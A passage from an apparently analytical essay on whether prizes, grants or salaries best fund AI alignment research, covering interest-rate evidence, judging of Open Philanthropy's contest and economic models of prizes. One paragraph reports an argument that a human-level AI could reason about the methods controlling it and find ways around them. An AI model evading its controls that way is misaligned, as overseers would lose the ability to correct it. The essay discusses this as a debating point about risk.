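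The formula treats growth as certain, and interest rates respond much less to a possibility. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% immediately and stay there. A 30-year bond pays the same amount either way, but if growth jumps, investors will be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them, so the bond loses about a fifth of its value. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 5% chance raises it by less than 0.2 points. The essay is therefore good evidence that investors in 2022 didn't think transformative AI was likely to come soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would have given it a 5% or a 20% chance, the kind of difference the funder needed to resolve.

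Readers raised other objections. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, so he couldn't see what the judges had learned. Another objection is that investors who expect AI soon have no good way to profit from being right, because the winnings arrive when everyone is dead or too rich to need them. Such investors might spend more, but a few of them couldn't move the market. Matthew Barnett questioned the prediction itself, because the prospect of living longer, or of falling far behind other people, could make investors save more and push rates down.

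Later evidence gives Barnett's doubt some support. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Investors may have been expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of catastrophe, or the gains from AI may have been going to wealthy people who save a lot. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

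The pattern also depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open-weight model release. With those releases included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy, and said the rate was still far below what investors would demand if they expected an AI-driven industrial revolution. The essay's description of investors' expectations has held up better than its assumption about how markets would react to news.

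Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) also turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a later version when discussing how AI might affect interest rates, a question that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated.

### Evolution and sudden jumps in ability

Quintin Pope's essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concerns the fear that an AI system's abilities will suddenly increase while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who have this fear often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

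Pope replied that this happened for a reason specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, so abilities grew slowly until people could pass large amounts of knowledge to their children. Pope argued that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove. Pope also considered two other ways AI might improve suddenly, and argued that people could manage both.

A commenter, Max H, answered that the danger begins when a system is about as capable as a person, however it got there. Such a system could think about the methods used to control it and find ways around them, so even a small, gradual improvement might be enough to create the danger. He wrote in September 2023 that existing training methods produced nothing near that level. Pope said he had considered systems of human ability or above, but Max H thought Pope had answered a weaker version of the argument.

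This is harder to check than a claim about interest rates. Years of steady progress would support Pope's view that jumps aren't inevitable, but they wouldn't rebut Max H's argument, which doesn't depend on a jump.

### Whether any judge changed their mind

Commenting on the results, Chris Leong noted that the winning essays were mostly sceptical of AI risk and asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had changed. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the funder, since the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the funder's views.

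That explains only part of the result. The judges' estimates of catastrophe ran from 5% to 50%, so an essay arguing for 90% would also have challenged them. The sceptics may have written better essays. But it is hard for anyone else to interpret a list of winners that leans one way when the judges say they barely changed their views.

Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, then asked whether any entry had changed any judge's mind in the ways the announcement described, and if not, why not. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in the thread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize and had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He expected most of the entrants' and judges' effort to be wasted. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would trust the winning essays because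 a prestigious funder had chosen them. Schukraft had said, however, that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion and that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently.

An essay can be informative without changing anyone's estimate. It might give one reason for more worry and another for less, or show which question to study next. A failed challenge is also useful, because if 135 people look for a fatal error and don't find one, the funder can be a little more confident that there isn't one. Open Philanthropy's criteria allowed for some of this, but they gave twice as much weight to changing beliefs as to clarifying concepts. Without a record of what the judges believed before and after, outsiders can't tell whether the judges learned something from an essay or merely admired it.

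Such a record would have taken little effort. With eight judges and 24 finalists, it would contain 192 pairs of numbers, and the funder could publish averages to keep the judges anonymous. The funder could also ask the judges again six months later, since someone who is impressed by an argument on first reading may change their mind after talking to a critic.

Paying entrants according to how much they change a judge's beliefs would be riskier than only recording the change. A brilliant but mistaken essay can change a judge's beliefs more than a correct one, and for these questions the funder would learn the truth too late to correct the payment. The funder will have to wait until 2043 to find out whether AGI came by then, and after an existential catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay. It is more practical to check which grants the funder made, refused or changed because of an entry.

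## When a prize is better than a grant or a salary

A prize generally suits a sponsor who can recognise a good result but can't judge people and plans before the work starts. Open Philanthropy, for example, held a contest because it couldn't name its best critic in advance. A grant generally suits a sponsor who can make those judgements, and one who already knows the right person for the job can pay them to do it.

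### What the sponsor has to know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, which pay for work in advance as grants do. Wright assumed that researchers often know more than the sponsor about the work's cost and value. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal account of how the choice depends on what sponsors and researchers know. According to Challenge Works, any of the three can be the best choice in Wright's model. Contracts work best when the research is predictable, while prizes work best when the problem is hard but not hopeless and capable researchers are scarce. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, also argue that no single way of supporting research is always best.

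Scarcity matters because a prize can attract too many people. Suppose a proof is worth $1 million to a sponsor, and each attempt costs $50,000 and has an independent 20% chance of success. A seventh attempt raises the chance of a proof by about 5.2 percentage points, which is worth $52,000. An eighth adds only $42,000, less than it costs, so seven attempts are ideal. But if the sponsor offers the full $1 million, 19 people will enter, because each can still expect to win slightly more than $50,000. The 12 extra attempts cost $600,000 but add only about $195,000 in value.

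A sponsor who knew all these figures could offer $450,000, which would attract seven entrants and cost about $356,000 on average. Seven grants of $50,000 would cost $350,000 and produce the same work. The choice matters only when the sponsor lacks some of this information. A sponsor who can't tell who is capable will give some of the grants to people who can't do the work, while one who doesn't know the cost of an attempt will set the prize too high or too low.

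Rietzke and Chen (2019), in *Push or Pull?*, model one researcher who doesn't mind risk and whose success depends on ability, on effort, and on spending that the sponsor can check. If the sponsor can observe effort but not ability, the best reward is a pure grant, which is the opposite of what the rule of thumb suggests.

The reason is that a prize overpays the ablest people. Suppose a weaker researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a stronger one has a 50% chance, and the work would cost either of them $20,000. The prize must be $200,000 to interest the weaker researcher. The stronger one can then expect to win $100,000 for $20,000 worth of work. A $20,000 grant covers the costs of both. (This assumes that the sponsor wants both to try. A $40,000 prize would attract only the stronger one, without the sponsor having to know which was which.)

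Rietzke and Chen find that a prize, combined with an entry fee that recovers much of the money, is best when the sponsor can judge researchers' ability but not their effort. When the sponsor can observe neither, the most able researchers should always get some of their reward as a prize, but it may be best to give less able ones only a grant. A grant can still make people work harder, because an hour's work achieves more with better equipment, but only if they gain something from success besides the sponsor's money. Many alignment researchers do, since they want the problem solved.

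Funders can also discourage idleness by refusing a researcher's next application. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that repeated grants therefore work much like prizes, except that researchers must first convince the funder that they are likely to succeed. Newcomers have no record to show, so repeated grants work best for people already in the field.

### Paying the winner with further work

A good idea often has to be developed before anyone can use it. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) ask whether a buyer should reward the inventor with cash or with the contract to develop the idea. They assume that the buyer can measure the idea's value but not the inventor's effort. They also assume that each firm able to develop the idea knows its own costs and will refuse a contract on which it expects to lose money.

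Che and colleagues show that the usual advice, to pay the inventor a cash prize and give the contract to the cheapest firm, is right if the buyer knows the firms' costs. If the buyer doesn't know them, it should first favour the inventor of a valuable idea when awarding the contract, and add cash only if the idea is especially valuable.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the inventor and one rival could each do the work, at a cost equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100,000. The buyer holds an auction and pays the winner the highest price at which it would still have won. If the buyer gives the inventor a £5,000 head start, the inventor wins unless the rival is at least £5,000 cheaper. This raises the inventor's expected profit by about £2,600 but the buyer's average payment by less than £400, because most of the gain comes out of the rival's profit. A cash prize of £2,600 would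 cost the buyer the full amount. Doubling the head start roughly doubles the inventor's gain but quadruples the cost to the buyer, so larger head starts are a worse bargain.

Chile and South Korea give extra points in a tender to whoever proposed the project. A funder of alignment research could similarly give contest winners extra points when they apply for grants. Entrants who want a career in the field might value this more than a few thousand dollars, and it would add little to the funder's costs if the winners were nearly as good as the other applicants.

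### Why grants replaced prizes in science

Prizes were a common way to pay for basic research in the eighteenth century. Historians of science have said that grants replaced them because grants work better. In *Patterns of Patronage*, Hanson (1998) tested another explanation: the kinds of patron who like grants became more common. He estimated that eighteenth-century scientific societies were especially likely to use grants if their patron was a government that was neither autocratic nor local. Such governments now pay for most basic research, so grants could have spread without being any better than prizes.

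Hanson also thinks that scientists' own interests helped grants replace prizes. According to *Robin Hanson on “Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science”* (2007), a report by the non-profit KEI of a talk he gave, outsiders preferred prizes because they wanted a more objective process, while established scientists preferred grants because they could use their influence to get them. In *Prizes versus Grants*, Hanson quotes a New York Times article that gives a better reason for grants. As science advanced, researchers needed expensive equipment and staff before they had any chance of a discovery. But the article adds that grants also made life easier for officials and scientists, because nobody knows in advance who will win a prize or when.

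Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, puts more of the blame on prizes themselves. Using records of inventors and industrial exhibitions in Britain, France and the United States, she finds that systems in which officials reward inventors had several disadvantages in design and practice. She also argues that many famous success stories are inaccurate, including one about Louis Daguerre, a pioneer of photography. *Prizes vs Patents* notes that the economist Michael Kremer opened his 1998 proposal for governments to buy patents by saying that France had bought Daguerre's in 1839. According to Khan, Daguerre never had a French patent and got his money by lobbying the government.

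The Longitude Prize of 1714 is also an imperfect example, because nobody officially won it and it worked partly as a series of grants. The board that ran it gave John Harrison several advances to build better clocks, and Parliament voted him a final payment in 1773.

Neither side has settled the dispute. Governments may have chosen grants for good reasons, and Hanson's correlation doesn't rule that out. Khan's evidence concerns inventions that people could patent and sell, but most research on existential risk has no market. The alternative to a prize is usually a grant, and officials can favour the well connected with grants too. Her objection therefore counts most against prizes with vague criteria, where the judges have almost as much discretion as a grant-maker.

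### Prizes in theory and in practice

Economists have mostly studied prizes that replace patents, in which the sponsor pays the inventor and gives the invention to the public. Sponsors rarely offer such prizes. They usually announce a prize in advance and let the winner keep any patents. *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* (Burstein and Murray, 2016) concludes that neither the economic nor the policy literature gives a satisfying justification for using prizes.

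In *Governing Innovation Prizes*, Burstein and Murray (2014) studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on a gallon of fuel. The organisers had to consult car engineers, environmental scientists and safety experts before they could set the target and write the rules. In a small field, some of the experts who help write the rules may also want to compete. As the technology developed, some of the rules no longer suited it, so the organisers changed them, and competitors complained that the requirements kept shifting. Competitors also worried that the organisers were applying the more flexible rules unevenly.

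Most models assume that the sponsor will pay as promised. Burstein and Murray argue that it is hard to make this promise believable when the rules may have to change. They recommend developing the rules in stages, openly and with the people affected, and having a fair way to settle disputes. The FTX Future Fund's second panel, which could have overruled the fund's own judges, was an attempt at a fair way to settle disputes.

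Alignment research is closer to the economists' models than cars are, because researchers usually publish their results and have no patent to sell. According to Challenge Works' summary of a 2018 paper, Galasso, Mitchell and Virag argue that cash gets entrants to meet the measured target, while a patent gives them a reason to improve everything the rules leave out, such as ease of use. The winner of an alignment prize lacks that incentive and may stop once the score is high enough. A sponsor who wants more than a high score will probably have to pay for it separately.

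### Grants and salaries for alignment research

Grants pay for far more alignment research than prizes do. The first round of the British government's Alignment Project funds about 60 projects in eight countries. By February 2026, the project had more than £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A second round was due to open that summer.

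The AI Alignment Prize, the ELK prize, the Inverse Scaling Prize, the AI Alignment Awards and Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid out about $680,000 in total. At $1.35 to the pound, the Alignment Project has more than 50 times as much money. It also gives researchers computing power and regular advice from AISI's scientists while they work, which a prize paid at the end can't do.

Much alignment research is at an early stage, where nobody can yet say exactly what a good result would look like. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a chapter in a book on innovation policy, argues that grants are likely to be the most effective way to support early-stage research. It acknowledges that scholars have studied grants less than prizes or patents, so the claim needs more testing.

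Rethink Priorities suggested in 2022 that very large salaries for alignment researchers might do more good than a very large prize. A salary buys roughly full-time work, while a contest might get ten hours of someone's spare time. Hiring would probably also take less time than running a contest.

The ELK prize's $274,000 could have employed two researchers for a year at $137,000 each, or about 4,000 hours of work. The 197 proposals would have taken about as long if each took 20 hours. But if each came from a different person who spent ten of those hours learning about the problem, the contest produced only about 2,000 hours of new thinking. The two employees would each have had to learn about the problem only once. They could also have spent months on a promising failure, and their employer could have moved them to a better question when one came up.

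But the contest was partly meant to teach entrants about the problem, and two employees can't offer as much variety as nearly 200 proposals, even fairly similar ones. An employer also has to know whom to hire. A sponsor who doesn't know could use a small contest as an audition and then offer the best entrants a salary or a grant, as the AI Alignment Awards might have done with Elliott Thornley. The contest would only need to identify promising people, and the longer-term funding would pay for the research.

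Prizes have a clearer advantage when an attempt takes little time or money and checking it takes even less, as with a short proof that a computer can verify or an attack that makes a chatbot break its rules. They are a poor choice for work that needs years of effort, expensive equipment or discretion.

### Getting a result used

Winning a prize doesn't get the result used. In 2014 Nesta, a British innovation charity, launched a new Longitude Prize for a quick test to help doctors prescribe antibiotics only when patients need them, because unnecessary use helps bacteria evolve resistance. The £8 million prize went unclaimed until 2024, when Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won it with a test for urinary infections that can show within about 45 minutes which antibiotic will work.

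But the award didn't oblige any health service to buy the test. A surgery has to pay for the machine and fit the test into a short appointment, whereas a doctor can guess and prescribe a cheap antibiotic immediately. Much of the benefit of slowing antibiotic resistance goes to other patients, years later, so the surgery has too little reason to use the test, just as the company once had too little reason to invent it.

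An advance market commitment deals with this by paying for use. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying poor countries vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. To get a share of the money, manufacturers had to commit to supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose, according to *Prizes vs Patents*, which summarises a 2020 review by Kremer, Levin and Snyder. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supplying 30 million doses a year. The review links the programme to more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved.

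As Kremer and his co-authors acknowledge, nobody knows how much of this would have happened anyway. Pneumococcal vaccination rates in these countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than rates for the rotavirus vaccine, which had support from the same international body but no such commitment. That is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines. The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development, so the programme is better evidence about manufacturing and distribution than about research. Kudymowa and colleagues cite an estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is poor value compared with other vaccine programmes, though they still consider the idea promising.

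A sponsor could use the same method for products that would help in a severe pandemic, such as better masks or equipment that disinfects the air. It's harder to apply to alignment, because research results such as proofs aren't sold by the unit. The closest equivalent might be for AI companies to promise in advance to test a winning method on their own models and publish what they find. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, but that doesn't commit them to using the results.

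### Harms and safeguards

Some of the harms a prize might do are specific to this field, such as drawing outsiders who don't understand the risks into making AI more capable. Nobody has published a study of what entrants went on to do, so there is no evidence for or against this. A $50,000 contest probably makes little difference, since AI companies already offer talented people far more than that, but a $1 billion prize might make a large difference.

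Rethink Priorities wasn't sure how to reduce this risk. One precaution would be to ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would pay for the work the prize rewards. Such a company would certainly pay for AI agents that make fewer mistakes, so a prize for those is risky, but it would have little use for Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof about shutdown.

A famous contest might also spread dangerous ideas, such as the belief that very powerful AI is coming soon, which could encourage people to race to build it. Rethink Priorities considered leaving the language of alignment out of the question, but a colleague pointed out that this might excite people about powerful AI without mentioning the danger. It also suggested publicising the contest through academic circles instead of the mass media. The concern about spreading dangerous ideas is also only an argument, and it has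 weakened since 2022. The British government itself warned, when it announced the Alignment Project, that increasingly powerful models could become hard to predict or control.

Biological knowledge is a more serious concern. A contest about engineered pandemics could lead somebody to work out how to make a virus more dangerous, and the sponsor would find out only when the entry arrived. There seems to be no documented case of a prize causing this, and scientists have published worrying work without a prize. In 2018, for example, a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. But a grant-maker can review a plan before the work starts and attach conditions to the money, which a prize sponsor can't do with entrants it has never met.

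The sponsor of a contest on pandemic risk should limit it to defences, such as masks, air filters and ways to detect an outbreak. Entrants should submit their work privately, and specialists should check it before anyone publishes it. These precautions don't bind people who lose or never enter, so for the most dangerous questions a sponsor should instead vet and employ a few researchers.

There is better evidence that prizes encourage secrecy between rivals. Economic theory predicts it, and the unexplained high scores in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest fit the prediction. Scientists who compete for grants and jobs keep secrets too, and nobody has measured whether contests are worse. A sponsor can require winners to publish their methods, but losers can still keep theirs secret. Paying for useful partial results during the contest would give all entrants a reason to share them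 earlier, as long as publishing a method didn't reduce its author's chance of winning the main prize.

Duplicated work is the easiest of these harms to observe, as in the ELK contest. Some duplication is worthwhile, since seven attempts were better than one in the example of the proof, but the sponsor usually can't limit the number of attempts to seven. It can reduce the duplication by offering less than the result is worth, or by asking for a one-page outline first and inviting only the most promising and varied entrants to continue. If it also pays those entrants for the second stage, the payment is a grant.
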